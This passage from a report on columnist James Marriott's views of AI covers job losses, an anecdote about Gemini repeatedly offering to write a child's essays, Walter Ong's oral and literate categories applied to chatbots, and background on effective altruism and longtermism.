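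Marriott's remark about unemployment is in the same issue and draws on a talk by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times about why life expectancy has stalled in English-speaking countries. Burn-Murdoch showed that people with average and long lives were doing about as well as before, but those who die youngest were dying even younger. Marriott linked this to unemployment, a sense of purposelessness, and the addiction and suicide that follow. He called the implications for a "potential coming wave of AI unemployment" alarming. He treats mass unemployment as a possibility and does not forecast its timing or size. He also reports Burn-Murdoch's view that the main problem seems to be growing social isolation. If so, the harm from losing jobs to AI would depend partly on whether people found company elsewhere.

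Marriott has also worried about AI in schools. In *Hideous shouting by hideous people, airline bankruptcy madness*, an issue from about May 2026, he quoted a New Yorker writer whose eleven-year-old daughter had been given a school laptop with Google's Gemini installed. Whenever she started an essay, a prompt offered to help her write it, and the offers kept coming even though she dismissed them. Marriott said that things like this made him sympathise with the "anti-AI diehards" who refuse to use the technology, but he didn't propose a ban.

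The same issue shows that he knows how such complaints can sound later. He had been reading about Lord Beveridge, the architect of Britain's welfare state, who watched television for ten days in a Bournemouth hotel in the 1950s and told the House of Lords that it was mostly "hideous shouting by hideous people". Marriott claimed the television refuseniks as his "spiritual forebears". He then recommended an hour-long BBC discussion of linguistic philosophy from 1977, and found it hilarious that people had thought television was destroying civilisation when it was broadcasting programmes like that.

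His Times columns in these months, as he described them in his newsletter, were about other subjects, including the crisis in universities, the Ivy League, cancel culture and social media videos of killings.

### Is a chatbot oral or literate?

In the newsletter, Marriott relays a conversation about Walter Ong between two American journalists, Derek Thompson and Joe Weisenthal. They asked whether AI belongs with oral or literate habits of mind, a distinction of Ong's that underlies Marriott's own argument.

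Thompson started from a passage in which Ong calls a written text "basically unresponsive". A speaker who makes a puzzling statement can explain it when asked, but a reader who returns to a puzzling passage in a book finds only the same words. Thompson said that AI has changed this, because a reader can now give a book to a chatbot such as Claude and talk about it. Chatbots in general combine literate material with an oral way of using it, since developers train them on an enormous quantity of writing and people use them by holding a conversation.

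Marriott calls the discussion interesting but doesn't give an answer, and his essay would support either one. A chatbot's answer stays on the screen, so a patient user could reread and check it like a printed page, or ask for a missing step. But a user can also keep asking for simpler versions and never return to the original. Someone who reads Kant with a chatbot's help may be doing more literate thinking than he could alone, or avoiding it altogether. We can't tell from Ong's categories which is more common, because that depends on how people behave.

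### Loss of control, effective altruism and longtermism

These worries are all about harm from AI that does well what people ask of it, such as writing reviews, taking over jobs or drafting pupils' essays. Marriott does not appear to have written about whether AI could escape human control or even cause human extinction. His most apocalyptic language is about culture. The 2023 podcast discussed a possible existential threat to the arts, not to humanity, and the subtitle of his 2025 essay, "And the end of civilisation", refers to a civilisation built on print. His sympathy for people who refuse to use AI appeared in an article about classrooms.

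Effective altruism and longtermism have done much to bring the question of extinction to public attention. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Longtermism, which grew up within it, is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of the philosopher's book, Michael Plant sets out MacAskill's three premises for longtermism: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Longtermists give high priority to preventing extinction because it would rule out all those future lives. No article by Marriott on either idea or its leading figures was available for this report, so it cannot attribute a view of them to him.
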